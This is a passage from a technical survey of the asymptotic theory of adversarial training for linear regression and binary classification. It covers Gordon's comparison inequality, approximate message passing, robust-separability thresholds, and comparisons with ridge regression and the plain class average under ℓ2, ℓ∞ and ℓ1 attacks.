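minimized over a and τ_g and maximized over β, γ and τ_h. R is the limiting cost of the residuals and depends on every scalar except τ_h. With an attack, it contains the error function and a threshold that solves a one-variable equation. Without an attack, γ is zero and R is δβ(a² + σ²)/(2(τ_g + β)). Eliminating τ_g and τ_h then leaves

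β(√δ √(a² + σ²) − a) − β²/2,

and its solution for a is the least-squares answer.

This reduction requires swapping the order of minimum and maximum several times. The auxiliary objective is not obviously convex in z and concave in u, because the term ‖u‖ h·z can have either sign. Javanmard and colleagues use the convexity of the primary problem to justify the exchange in the limit. Their final objective is convex in the variables to be minimized and concave in the others, and they show that a has a unique solution. Convexity also ensures that when the random objective converges at each point, its solution converges too.

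The scalars describe the fitted parameter itself. Its lengths and angles are those of

θ = (θ₀ + noise) / (1 + aγ/(τ_h‖θ‖)),

where the noise is a random vector of length aβ/τ_h. Least squares at δ = 2 adds noise of length 1 to θ₀ and does not shrink the result. Training with ε = 0.5 adds noise of length 0.85 and multiplies the sum by 0.59. The absolute values in the loss leave a trace in the residuals: about 8% of the training points have a residual of exactly zero.

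The risks follow from a and ‖θ‖ alone. In the example, a² is 0.42 and ‖θ‖ is 0.78. The standard risk is therefore 1.42, and the formula in the first section gives a robust risk of 2.31 for a test budget of 0.5. In the same setting, least squares has a parameter of length √2, a standard risk of 2 and a robust risk of 4.10.

### Approximate message passing and state evolution

Tanner and colleagues take a different route for classification. Their labels come from a linear rule with noise, and they train with a decreasing convex loss ℓ and a ridge penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖². A defence matrix M sets the strength of the training adversary in each direction. They scale θ₀ so that its typical entry does not shrink with d and divide each prediction by √d. The training objective is then

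Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ xᵢ·θ/√d − ε√P) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², with P = θ·Mθ/d.

The derivation treats P as a separate variable and uses a multiplier P̂ to enforce its definition. When P and P̂ are fixed, the problem becomes ordinary, non-adversarial training with every margin reduced by ε√P and an extra penalty proportional to P̂ θ·Mθ. Existing theorems cover such problems, so the new work is to find the values of P and P̂ consistent with the resulting θ.

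Approximate message passing solves this problem by alternating between two updates. It first computes the predictions for all training inputs and adjusts each towards a lower loss. It then uses these adjustments to update θ and shrinks θ according to the penalties. Tanner and colleagues also recompute P and P̂ in every round.

A plain iteration of this kind is hard to analyse because θ depends on X after the first round, so the predictions Xθ are no longer Gaussian. Approximate message passing subtracts a correction, the Onsager term, that removes this dependence in high dimensions. The input to each update then behaves like a signal plus fresh Gaussian noise, and a few means and variances describe it completely. State evolution is the recursion that computes these means and variances for each round from their values in the previous one. When the algorithm converges, its output minimizes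 the training objective, so a fixed point of state evolution describes the trained classifier.

The fixed point satisfies eight self-consistent equations in eight unknowns. Four unknowns describe the classifier: m measures its alignment with θ₀, q is the variance of its predictions, V measures how strongly one sample can change its own prediction, and P is the squared defence norm. Their counterparts m̂, q̂, V̂ and P̂ describe what the training data contribute. Training without an adversary would require only six equations, because P and P̂ would drop out.

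Half of the equations are simple when the inputs and the defence treat all directions equally. With ‖θ₀‖² = d, they are

m = m̂/(λ + V̂ + P̂)

q = (m̂² + q̂)/(λ + V̂ + P̂)²

V = 1/(λ + V̂ + P̂)

P = q.

The classifier's coordinates are m̂ times those of θ₀ plus Gaussian noise of variance q̂, all divided by λ + V̂ + P̂. As in regression, the result is a shrunken, noisy copy of the true parameter. P̂ adds to λ in the denominator, so adversarial training acts partly as a ridge penalty whose strength the data determine.

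The other half depends on the loss. Let p be the prediction for a training input when the model has not used that input. Including it changes the prediction to the value t that minimizes

(t − p)²/(2V) + ℓ(yt − ε√P).

The scaled change is f = (t − p)/V. Then q̂ = δE[f²] and V̂ = −δE[∂f/∂p], where the averages are over Gaussian p and the label y. P̂ is proportional to δ(ε/√P)E[yf], and m̂ is an average of f weighted by how sharply the probability of the label changes with x·θ₀. The regression proof contains the same one-sample problem, with τ_g/β in place of V.

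To solve the system, one starts with a guess and alternates between its two halves. Tanner and colleagues also derive the equations with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics.

The classification errors follow from two combinations of the unknowns. Let c be the correlation between the classifier's prediction and the noisy score whose sign is the label. Let k be the largest shift that the test-time attack can cause, in standard deviations of the prediction. Without label noise and with ‖θ₀‖² = d, c is m/√q. For an ℓ2 attack on inputs with identity covariance, k is ε_test. With φ for the standard Gaussian density, the formulas of Tanner and colleagues become

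standard error = arccos(c)/π

boundary error = 2 ∫₀ᵏ φ(r) Φ(cr/√(1 − c²)) dr.

The integral is over inputs within k standard deviations of the decision boundary, weighted by the probability that the classifier labels them correctly. For c = 0.8 and k = 0.5, the standard error is 20.5% and the boundary error is 24.0%, so the robust error is 44.4%. As c approaches 1, the standard error goes to zero and the boundary error goes to 38%, which is the robust error of θ₀ in the first section.

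Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, derive equations of the same kind for ℓp attacks with p above 1, including ℓ∞. The errors depend on three summary statistics: m, q and the average of |θⱼ| raised to the power p∗, where 1/p + 1/p∗ = 1. For an ℓ∞ attack, p∗ is 1, so the third statistic is the average absolute weight. This statistic depends on how the weight is spread over the coordinates, so knowing the length of θ₀ is not enough, and they assume that its entries are independent draws from a known distribution. The shrinkage of each coordinate also changes form. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the extra penalty is proportional to |θⱼ|, which can set coordinates to exactly zero.

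### What the proofs assume

Both routes require Gaussian inputs, because Gordon's inequality compares Gaussian processes and the proof of state evolution starts from a Gaussian matrix. The features may be correlated. Javanmard and colleagues derive only the identity-covariance case but note that their analysis extends to others, and Tanner and colleagues allow a general covariance. For random features models, theorists first have to argue that the nonlinear features act like Gaussian ones with matching covariance. Results for other non-Gaussian data need a separate argument or simulations.

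The training objective must also be convex in θ. For linear models, it is convex after the inner maximization if the loss is convex and, in classification, also decreasing. Without convexity, Gordon's inequality still gives a lower bound on the training loss, but it no longer determines the errors of the trained model. This is one obstacle to applying the method to networks in which all layers are trained.

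As n and d grow, the sample ratio has to stay fixed, and the signal, noise and attack have to stay comparable in size. For ℓ∞ attacks on models with many small weights, this requires scaling the budget as 1/√d, as described in the first section.

For structured data, Tanner and colleagues also require the variances of the features, the strengths of the attack and defence in each direction, and the coordinates of θ₀ to have a joint limiting distribution as d grows. The attack and defence matrices must be independent of θ₀, which rules out a defence designed with knowledge of the true parameter.

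The equations describe the exact minimizer of the training objective. Training that stops early returns a different parameter, and deriving that parameter's errors requires a theory of the optimization path.

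## Linear regression: the effects of perturbation budget and sample ratio

Adversarial training gives linear regression lower robust risk than least squares does, whether samples are scarce or plentiful. It also lowers the standard risk when samples are scarce, but raises it when they are plentiful unless the perturbation budget is very small. Javanmard and colleagues derived these results from the scalar equations of the previous section. Ridge regression achieves the same improvement in standard risk without an adversary.

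### Algorithmic trade-off curves

To trace a trade-off curve, one fixes the sample ratio and the test budget, varies the training budget, and records the standard and robust risks of each fitted model. The table lists these risks for the running example, with σ and the length of θ₀ equal to 1 and ε_test equal to 0.5. Each cell gives the standard risk and then the robust risk, both computed by solving the limiting equations numerically.

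| ε_train | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 10 | Unlimited data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.50 / 4.42 | infinite | 2.00 / 4.10 | 1.11 / 2.28 | 1.00 / 2.05 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 / 4.42 | 2.87 / 5.61 | 1.53 / 2.87 | 1.12 / 1.98 | 1.05 / 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 / 4.20 | 1.88 / 3.32 | 1.42 / 2.31 | 1.25 / 1.84 | 1.23 / 1.76 |
| 1 | 1.90 / 2.91 | 1.65 / 2.19 | 1.70 / 1.97 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 |

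(At δ = 0.5, the entry for a budget of zero is for the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest parameter that fits the training data perfectly. Adversarial training approaches it as the budget goes to zero.)

At δ = 2, raising the budget from 0 to 0.5 lowers both the standard and the robust risk, so there is no trade-off in this range. The standard risk is lowest at a budget of about 0.52. Beyond that, it rises while the robust risk keeps falling to its minimum of 1.97, at a budget of about 1.05. At δ = 10, the standard risk is lowest at a budget of about 0.12, and the robust risk is lowest at about 0.60, where it is 1.83.

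As δ grows, the curves approach the Pareto frontier. Javanmard and colleagues prove that for every point on the frontier, some training budget reaches it when n and d go to infinity first and δ afterwards. This is because, with unlimited data, the average training loss equals the robust risk at a budget of ε_train, so training returns the shrunken copy of θ₀ that minimizes this risk. Raising ε_train from 0 to ε_test shortens the copy from its full length to the most robust length, so these budgets cover the whole frontier. Javanmard and colleagues also trained models by gradient descent in 1,000 dimensions, and the measured risks were close to the predicted curves.

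With limited data, the training budget that gives the lowest robust risk can be larger than the test budget, and at δ = 2 it is about twice as large. One reason is that the model has partly fitted the noise, so its residuals are smaller on the training data than on fresh inputs. The training objective therefore underestimates the damage from an attack, and a larger budget compensates for this. Ribeiro and colleagues also found in experiments that the best training budget was not always the test budget.

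If the budget is large enough, training returns the zero model. Ribeiro and colleagues show that this happens exactly when ε_train is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where y holds the n responses and the numerator uses the attack norm. For the Gaussian model and ℓ2 attacks, this threshold tends to

√(π/2) √(‖θ₀‖²/(‖θ₀‖² + σ²) + 1/δ).

In the example, it falls from 1.98 at δ = 0.5 to 1.25 at δ = 2 and 0.97 at δ = 10. With unlimited data, it falls to 0.89, the value at which the zero model becomes the most robust linear model.

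At δ = 0.5, where there are half as many samples as dimensions, no training budget gives a robust risk below 2, the zero model's risk, because the fitted parameter points too far away from θ₀. In this example, a nonzero parameter can have a lower robust risk than the zero model only if the cosine of its angle with θ₀ exceeds 0.56, and the fitted parameter's cosine stays below 0.47. Adversarial training lowers the robust risk from 4.42, but only by moving the fitted parameter closer to zero.

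### Why the effect on standard risk depends on the sample ratio

In the example, the standard risk is

1 + (1 − m)² + v²,

where the fitted parameter is mθ₀ plus random noise of length v. The term (1 − m)² is the squared bias from shrinking θ₀, and v² is the variance that comes from the random sample. Adversarial training reduces m and v together.

At δ = 2, least squares has no bias and a variance of 1. A budget of 0.5 cuts the variance to 0.26 and adds a squared bias of 0.16, so the standard risk falls from 2 to 1.42. At δ = 10, least squares has a variance of only 0.11. The same budget cuts the variance by 0.07 and adds a squared bias of 0.21, so the standard risk rises from 1.11 to 1.25.

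A sufficiently small budget still helps at δ = 10. For δ > 1, Javanmard and colleagues show that the standard risk begins at its least-squares value and initially falls at the rate

2√(2/π) σ³ δ^(3/2) / ((δ − 1)² √(σ² + (δ − 1)‖θ₀‖²))

per unit of training budget. This rate is positive at every finite sample ratio if there is any noise. A slight shrinkage reduces the variance in proportion to the shrinkage, while the squared bias grows only as its square. In the example the rate is 3.2 at δ = 2 and 0.2 at δ = 10. The curve at δ = 10 is therefore almost flat near zero, and the best budget lowers the standard risk by only about 0.01.

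As δ approaches 1 from above, the rate goes to infinity. The matrix XᵀX is then nearly singular, so small noise in the responses causes large errors in some directions of the least-squares parameter. These errors make the parameter long, and even a small budget penalizes long parameters heavily. At δ = 1, a budget of 0.25 reduces the standard risk from infinity to 2.87.

When δ is further below 1, a small budget has much less effect, and at δ = 0.5 a budget of 0.25 barely changes the standard risk. Ribeiro and colleagues explain this with a result that holds for any attack norm. If the rows of X are linearly independent and there are fewer samples than dimensions, adversarial training with any positive budget up to some threshold returns exactly the interpolator with the smallest dual norm. They compute the threshold from the training data.

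We can see why from a single training point with response 1 and an input x of length 1. For the parameter αx, the square root of the adversarial loss is |1 − α| + ε|α|, which changes at the constant rate ε − 1 between α = 0 and α = 1. The loss is therefore smallest at α = 1, which fits the point exactly, if ε is below 1, and at α = 0 if ε is above 1. Ridge regression would shrink α below 1 for any positive penalty, because its squared error is smooth and almost flat near a perfect fit.

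With many Gaussian training points, the exact threshold depends on the most extreme point and slowly falls to zero as the sample grows, so the large-sample equations give a gradual change. At δ = 0.5, the model exactly fits more than 99% of the training points at a budget of 0.25 and about 87% at a budget of 0.5. The standard risk is lowest at a budget of about 1.36.

### Comparison with tuned ridge regression

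Javanmard and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "improves generalization in the overparametrized regime" compared with training that uses neither an adversary nor a penalty. For isotropic Gaussian inputs and ℓ2 attacks, there is a general argument that adversarial training cannot have a lower standard risk than ridge regression with the best penalty.

The ℓ2 adversarial loss depends on θ only through its predictions and its length, so rotating all the inputs rotates the fitted parameter in the same way. Methods with this property are called rotation-equivariant. Isotropic Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after a rotation, so the risk of such a method is the same for every θ₀ of a given length and equals the average risk over all directions of θ₀. The Bayesian posterior mean, with all directions equally likely under the prior, has the lowest average risk. In high dimensions,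 a uniformly random vector of fixed length is almost the same as a Gaussian vector, for which the posterior mean is ridge regression.

*Optimal Estimation and Prediction for Dense Signals in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2012) proves that ridge regression with the ideal penalty is asymptotically optimal among rotation-equivariant estimators. *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension* (2016) uses the same symmetry to show that ridge regression asymptotically has the lowest worst-case risk over all θ₀ of a given length. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) shows that tuned ridge regression has a strictly lower standard risk than unregularized training (minimum-norm least squares) at every sample ratio and noise level.

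If ridge regression minimizes the mean squared residual plus λ‖θ‖², the best penalty is λ = σ²/(δ‖θ₀‖²). With this penalty, the standard risk in the example is 1 + (√(δ² + 4) − δ)/2. The next table compares this risk with that of adversarial training at the budget that minimizes it.

| Sample ratio δ | Least squares or minimum-norm interpolator | Adversarial training | Best budget | Tuned ridge |
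| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.79 | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| 1 | infinite | 1.63 | 0.87 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.12 | 1.10 |

Adversarial training comes within 0.01 of tuned ridge at all four sample ratios but never does better. It improves on least squares because perturbing the inputs is a form of regularization.

The same argument extends to robust risk. Among parameters of a fixed length, the one best aligned with θ₀ has the lowest standard and robust risks, and tuned ridge regression has the best alignment of any rotation-equivariant method. So no such method has a lower robust risk than the tuned ridge estimate multiplied by a suitable constant. At δ = 2, the ridge estimate scaled by the best constant has a robust risk of 1.95, compared with 1.97 for adversarial training at its best budget.

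Xing (2023), in *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression*, studies a method that rescales in this way. It fits a ridge regression to the labelled data, uses the fit to generate responses for unlimited unlabelled inputs, and then trains adversarially on those. For isotropic inputs, the second stage only multiplies the ridge parameter by a constant. Xing derives the exact limits. In simulations with 100 labelled samples, the method had a lower robust risk than ordinary adversarial training when d/n was large. However, it relies on knowing the noise variance and having unlimited inputs.

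The second stage treats the ridge estimate as if it were the truth, so the best penalty for the combined method differs from the best penalty for standard risk. In simulations with 50 labelled samples, 200 dimensions and little noise, the best penalty was near zero without an attack, about 1 for a budget of 0.3 and about 3 for 0.5. Choosing the penalty by the error on clean data would therefore give one that is too small.

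The rotation argument depends on isotropic inputs. For other covariances, *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for ridge to be optimal among continuous spectral filters, which shrink each principal direction of the data by an amount that depends on its variance. When the conditions fail, no ridge penalty achieves the lowest possible risk in this class. Other regularizers could then beat ridge, but this does not show that adversarial training does. The rotation argument also doesn't cover ℓ∞ attacks, because rotating a parameter can change its ℓ1 norm.

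### Double descent

Double descent is a pattern in which test error rises to a peak as a model becomes more complex and then falls again. In linear regression without an adversary, the peak is at d = n, where the least-squares risk from the previous section becomes infinite. In the example, with fewer samples than dimensions, the minimum-norm interpolator has standard risk

1 + (1 − δ) + δ/(1 − δ).

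The term 1 − δ is the share of θ₀ that the samples do not determine, and δ/(1 − δ) is the effect of noise. At d = n there is only one interpolator, and fitting the noise exactly can require a parameter with a very large norm. When d > n there are many interpolators, and the one with the smallest norm is much less sensitive to noise.

Javanmard and colleagues find the same pattern after adversarial training, in both theory and simulations, but the peak is lower and occurs at a larger d/n. In the example, the standard risk peaks at about 3.7 when d/n is about 1.3 for a budget of 0.25, and at about 2.5 when d/n is about 1.7 for a budget of 0.5.

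The peak moves because the adversary increases the training loss more when the parameter vector has a larger norm. When d is only slightly larger than n, every interpolator has a large norm, so the trained model leaves many residuals nonzero. It interpolates only when d/n is large enough for an interpolator with a small norm to exist. At a budget of 0.5, the model fits 27% of training points exactly at d/n = 1, 72% at 1.67 and 87% at 2. Ribeiro and colleagues reach the same conclusion by measuring the largest budget at which training still returns the interpolator. In their simulations with 60 samples, this budget grew as they added features.

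One can also understand the shift by comparing the budget with the amount of regularization the problem needs. The best ridge penalty grows in proportion to d/n, and the best training budget in the table above also rises, from 0.12 to 1.36. A budget of 0.5 is about right at d/n = 0.5 but too small at 1.7. If one tunes the ridge penalty at every d/n, the peak disappears and the standard risk rises steadily towards 2.

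In the example, the risk beyond the peak falls towards 2, the risk of the zero model, because the interpolator shrinks towards zero. This second descent is therefore not evidence that larger models predict better. Without an adversary, the standard risk is lowest at small d/n, where samples are plentiful. Increasing d/n here also makes the problem harder, since every new input dimension carries part of the signal, whereas a random features model can grow while the problem stays the same.

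Robust risk also has a peak, which Xing found in simulations of least squares, ordinary adversarial training and the two-stage method, with attacks of size 0.3.

### Results for other attack norms

The exact theory of Javanmard and colleagues covers only ℓ2 attacks. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, say that the Gaussian comparison used to derive it gives no analytic results beyond ℓ2 attacks on isotropic inputs. Later regression results for general norms are mostly upper bounds or equivalences with known methods.

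Under ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training behaves much like the Lasso, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the squared loss and sets many coefficients to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted both to data on 442 diabetes patients with 10 variables, and the coefficients were almost indistinguishable as the amount of regularization varied. They also proved a bound on the error of the fitted predictions at the training inputs. If w is the noise vector and ε_train exceeds 3‖Xᵀw‖∞/‖w‖₁, then

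(1/n)‖X(θ − θ₀)‖² ≤ 8ε_train‖θ₀‖₁ (‖w‖₁/n + 10ε_train‖θ₀‖₁).

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so the required budget does not depend on the noise level. The usual Lasso penalty does depend on it, so that penalty has to be estimated or tuned. One experiment predicted a trait of wheat plants from their genes, using random numbers in place of the unknown noise in this rule. The resulting model performed about as well as a Lasso with a penalty chosen by cross-validation.

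The bound is useful when the parameter is sparse and the sample is very large. Suppose θ₀ has a single nonzero coefficient of 1, σ = 1 and d = n. At n = 10,000, the smallest budget that the theorem allows gives a bound of about 2.7, well above the zero model's error of about 1. At n = 1,000,000 the bound is about 0.15, and it tends to zero as n grows. Tuned ridge regression cannot take advantage of sparsity, so its error does not tend to zero when d = n. The exact error of ℓ∞ training at n = 10,000 could be far below the bound, so the bound is little help in determining which budget is best at that size.

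*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) extends this analysis to methods in which the adversary can divide a shared budget among the training points. If tᵢ is the size of the perturbation at point i, the average of tᵢᵖ must be at most εᵖ, for some p between 2 and infinity. When p is infinite, every point has the same limit and the method is ordinary adversarial training. When p is 2 and the attack norm is ℓ∞, the method is the square-root Lasso, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the root mean squared residual.

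Stefansson and colleagues prove that the error at the training inputs falls at least as fast as 1/√n for every method in the family, with a budget that does not depend on the noise level. For ℓ∞ attacks, it falls as fast as 1/n if θ₀ is sparse and the inputs are not too strongly correlated. They also show that training with a small budget returns the minimum-norm interpolator when there are more dimensions than samples, and that training with a large budget returns zero.

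## Binary classification: separability, attack norm and sample size

In regression, a training budget changes both the length and the direction of the fitted parameter, and both affect the risks. A linear classifier's errors depend only on its direction, so the effect of a training budget depends on whether the budget turns the classifier towards the class mean or away from it. For the Gaussian mixture, the direction of this turn depends on the attack norm and on whether some linear classifier can fit every training point under attack.

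### The threshold for robust separability

A training set is robustly separable at budget ε if some θ satisfies

yᵢ xᵢ·θ > ε‖θ‖∗ for every training point i.

When the data are robustly separable, some θ labels every training point correctly under every allowed perturbation. Scaling up this θ drives the adversarial training loss toward zero, so the loss has no finite minimizer. If the data are not robustly separable, the minimizer is finite.

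Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi proved that there is a sharp threshold δ* between the two cases. In the proportional limit, the data are robustly separable with probability approaching one if δ is below δ*, and with probability approaching zero if δ is above it. For ℓ2 attacks and identity covariance, their formula can be rewritten as

δ* = max over c of (1 − c²) / E[(ε + g − c‖μ‖₂)₊²],

where c is the cosine of the angle between θ and the class mean μ, g is a standard Gaussian, and (·)₊ replaces negative numbers by zero.

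The numerator and denominator arise in the same way as the two terms in the least-squares example. Suppose we choose a unit vector θ before seeing the data. Its margin on a training point is c‖μ‖₂ plus Gaussian noise, and this margin falls short of ε by the amount inside the brackets. The n shortfalls form a vector whose length is √n times the square root of the denominator. If we instead choose the part of θ perpendicular to μ after seeing the data, we can offset a shortfall vector of length up to √d √(1 − c²). The data are separable if this is enough to cover the shortfalls for some c.

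For a mean of length 1, the threshold falls quickly as the budget grows:

| ℓ2 budget ε | Threshold δ* |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.70 |
| 0.25 | 2.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 0.72 |

No linear classifier does better than chance on attacked test points at a budget of 1, because the adversary can cancel the whole mean. Yet some classifier labels every attacked training point correctly when there are half as many samples as dimensions. So perfect robust accuracy on the training set is not evidence of robustness on new data.

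A longer mean raises the threshold if the budget stays fixed. At a budget of 0.5, doubling the mean's length from 1 to 2 raises the threshold from 1.51 to about 6. If the budget grows with the mean, the threshold can fall. Doubling both from 1 to 2 lowers it from 0.72 to 0.43.

For other attack norms, the direction of the mean matters too. The numerator then contains the spherical width of the set of possible perpendicular parts of θ, which is how far the set extends in a random direction, on average. The budget limits this set by capping the dual norm of θ, so the width measures how much freedom the classifier still has to fit noise. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the cap is on the ℓ1 norm, so a classifier with a few large weights can have a larger ℓ2 norm than one with many small weights.

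Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi extended the threshold to unequal variances, provided μ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Without an attack, only the variance along μ matters, because rescaling the other features does not affect separability. The other variances also matter under attack, because a feature with a large variance needs only a small weight to change the predictions, and small weights limit how much the adversary can change them. More variance perpendicular to μ therefore makes the training set easier to separate robustly, although these directions carry no information about the class.

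### Below the threshold

When the data are robustly separable, many classifiers have an adversarial training loss of essentially zero. Gradient descent with a small step size selects one of them. Its length grows without limit, and its direction converges to that of the solution of

minimize ‖θ‖₂ subject to yᵢ xᵢ·θ − ε‖θ‖∗ ≥ 1 for every i.

For an ℓ2 attack, this direction does not depend on ε. Let θ = ru, where r is the length of θ and u is a unit vector, and let M(u) be the smallest value of yᵢ xᵢ·u over the training set. The constraints become r(M(u) − ε) ≥ 1, so the shortest solution along u has length 1/(M(u) − ε). This length is smallest when M(u) is largest, so the optimal u is the direction of the ordinary maximum-margin classifier.

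Training with an ℓ2 budget therefore has no effect on either test error as long as the data stay robustly separable. Robust accuracy falls as the test attack grows, by the same amount as for a classifier trained without an adversary. With a mean of length 1, the standard test error is 32.0% at δ = 0.5 for every budget below 1.29, and 28.2% at δ = 2 for every budget below 0.33.

For a general attack, the same argument shows that training maximizes M(u) − ε‖u‖∗. Vectors of equal Euclidean length can have different dual norms, so the budget ε now affects which direction training selects. An ℓ∞ budget penalizes the ℓ1 norm and favours classifiers with few nonzero weights. An ℓ1 budget penalizes the largest weight and favours weights of similar size.

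For a single training point with yx = (2, 1), the best direction is (2, 1) without an attack or under an ℓ2 attack. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.5 reduces both coordinates, so the best direction becomes (1.5, 0.5). An ℓ1 attack with the same budget reduces only the larger coordinate, which gives (1.5, 1).

In their simulations, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi drew the coordinates of μ from a Gaussian distribution, so the mean was neither sparse nor flat. Both kinds of budget then lowered standard accuracy in the separable regime. The loss is modest for ℓ∞ attacks. At δ = 0.5, their equations imply that the standard classification error rises from 32.0% to 32.9% as the budget goes from zero to 1/√d. With a sparse mean, an ℓ∞ budget might instead raise standard accuracy, because it favours sparse classifiers, which match such a mean.

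### ℓ2 budgets above the threshold

Once the training budget is too large for robust separability, increasing it further in ℓ2 adversarial training raises standard accuracy. The table gives the standard error followed by the robust error at ε_test = 0.5, both in percent, for a mean of length 1. The values come from numerically solving the limiting equations for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin).

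| ε_train | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29.8 / 48.8 | 28.2 / 46.9 | 19.1 / 35.4 |
| 0.5 | 29.8 / 48.8 | 24.5 / 42.4 | 17.6 / 33.3 |
| 1 | 25.9 / 44.2 | 21.2 / 38.3 | 17.0 / 32.5 |
| Just below the largest useful budget | 24.0 / 41.8 | 20.7 / 37.6 | 17.0 / 32.5 |

With unlimited data, the lowest errors are 15.9% and 30.9%. The largest useful budget is the length of the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set, which tends to √(‖μ‖₂² + 1/δ). This limit is 1.41, 1.22 and 1.05 in the three columns. At larger budgets, training returns the zero vector, which cannot classify anything.

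The improvement comes from how training weights the data. Let fᵢ be the steepness of the loss at training point i under attack. Setting the gradient of the training objective to zero shows that θ points along the weighted sum Σᵢ fᵢyᵢxᵢ. Points with wide margins get little or no weight. The limiting equations then give

c = 1/√(1 + ρ/(δ‖μ‖₂²)),

where ρ is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. It is 1 if all weights are equal and larger otherwise. The classifier is as accurate as a plain average of only n/ρ points.

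At δ = 2, the maximum-margin classifier has ρ = 4, so it does no better than an average of a quarter of the training points. A larger budget subtracts more from every margin, which moves more points onto the sloping part of the hinge loss, where every point gets equal weight. The share of the data that would have to be averaged to match the classifier rises to 46% at a budget of 0.5 and 88% at a budget of 1.

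Because ρ is at least 1, ℓ2 adversarial training with any convex decreasing loss can approach the performance of the plain average of yᵢxᵢ but cannot beat it. This average is linear discriminant analysis for balanced classes and a covariance known to be the identity. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi compared the two methods and found that the average had higher robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, though usually only slightly. Similarly, adversarial training in regression can do no better than tuned ridge.

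In regression, increasing the attack budget beyond the optimum shrinks the parameter too far and raises the standard risk again. Shrinking a classifier's parameter does not reduce its accuracy, so standard accuracy keeps rising with the budget until training returns a zero parameter.

### ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets above the threshold

Under ℓ∞ attacks, standard accuracy rises only up to a point. The next table uses the same hinge loss and a mean with Gaussian coordinates and length 1. Budgets are in units of 1/√d, and the robust error uses a test budget of 0.5.

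| ε_train × √d | δ = 2 | δ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 28.2 / 42.9 | 19.1 / 31.8 |
| 0.5 | 27.1 / 39.4 | 18.8 / 28.4 |
| 1 | 25.3 / 34.4 | 21.6 / 28.7 |
| 1.5 | 27.8 / 34.3 | 26.7 / 31.8 |
| 2 | 32.0 / 36.6 | 33.0 / 36.3 |

At δ = 2, the data are robustly separable up to a budget of about 0.44, and the standard error rises from 28.2% to 28.5% over this range. It then falls to about 25.2% near a budget of 0.9 and rises again. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found this pattern, in which standard accuracy falls, rises and falls again, in both theory and simulation. At δ = 10, the data are not robustly separable at any budget, so standard accuracy does not fall at first. The standard error is lowest at a budget of about 0.3.

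According to the limiting equations, each weight is proportional to a soft-thresholded, noisy copy of the corresponding coordinate of μ, where the noise has variance ρ/n. Soft-thresholding moves the noisy value towards zero by ε_train, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is smaller than ε_train. A larger training budget ε_train brings ρ closer to 1, which reduces the noise, as it does for ℓ2 attacks, but it also sets more coordinates to zero.

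For a mean with Gaussian coordinates, thresholding always reduces standard accuracy, because the best estimate of a Gaussian coordinate from a noisy observation is proportional to the observation, and a thresholded estimate is not. In the separable regime, ρ hardly changes, so the only visible effect is the accuracy lost to thresholding. Just above the separability threshold, ρ falls quickly and accuracy improves. At large budgets, ρ is already close to 1, and only the loss from thresholding still grows.

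More data lowers the best training budget because there is less noise to remove. It also lowers the training budget that minimizes robust error, from more than twice the test budget at δ = 2 to about 1.5 times the test budget at δ = 10. At δ = 2, setting ε_train equal to ε_test gives a robust error of 39.4%, although 34.3% is attainable.

Even under ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training is not always worthwhile. At δ = 2, the plain average of yᵢxᵢ has a standard error of 20.7% and a robust error of 33.8%, lower than every pair in the table. At δ = 10, the average has a standard error of 17.0% and a robust error of 29.0%, and training with a budget of 0.5 gives a slightly lower robust error but a higher standard error. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that when the training and test budgets are equal, adversarial training beats the average once the budget exceeds a value that depends on δ.

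They also found that standard accuracy rises and later falls for ℓ1 attacks above the separability threshold. An ℓ1 adversary can put the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight, so training caps the largest weights. The plain average doesn't cap them, so in high dimensions its largest weight becomes very large relative to a typical one, and its robust accuracy goes to zero.

These predictions closely match simulations at moderate size. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi tested them against classifiers trained in 400 dimensions, averaging the results over 100 trials, for all three attack norms.

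### How accuracy changes as data accumulate

Taheri and colleagues analyze both the mixture and the linear rule, and they allow a ridge penalty in the training objective. With a small positive penalty, the minimizer is finite even if the data are robustly separable, so one set of equations covers both the separable and non-separable cases.

They trained with the hinge loss and ℓ∞ attacks, mostly on the mixture. At very small sample ratios, the standard error was nearly the same for every training budget. Adversarial training lowered the standard error at intermediate ratios and raised it at large ones. Likewise, in the ℓ∞ table above, a budget of 1/√d lowers the standard error at δ = 2 and raises it at δ = 10. For test budgets of 0.5/√d and 0.9/√d, the training budget that gave the lowest robust error was usually larger than the test budget and decreased as δ grew.

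For ℓ2 attacks, they proved that the robust error converges to the lowest possible value as δ grows. The result assumes an isotropic mixture with a mean of length 1, and training and test budgets between 0 and 1, which may differ. With unlimited data and a fixed length of θ, the spread of the attacked margin doesn't depend on the direction of θ, and its average is highest when θ points along μ. Minimizing any decreasing loss therefore gives that direction, which is optimal for every test budget. The upper limit on the training budget is needed because training returns zero once the budget exceeds the length of the mean.

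This convergence can be slow if the training budget is small. In the ℓ2 table at δ = 10, the robust error without adversarial training is still 4.5 percentage points above the minimum, and with a training budget of 1 it is still 1.6 points above.

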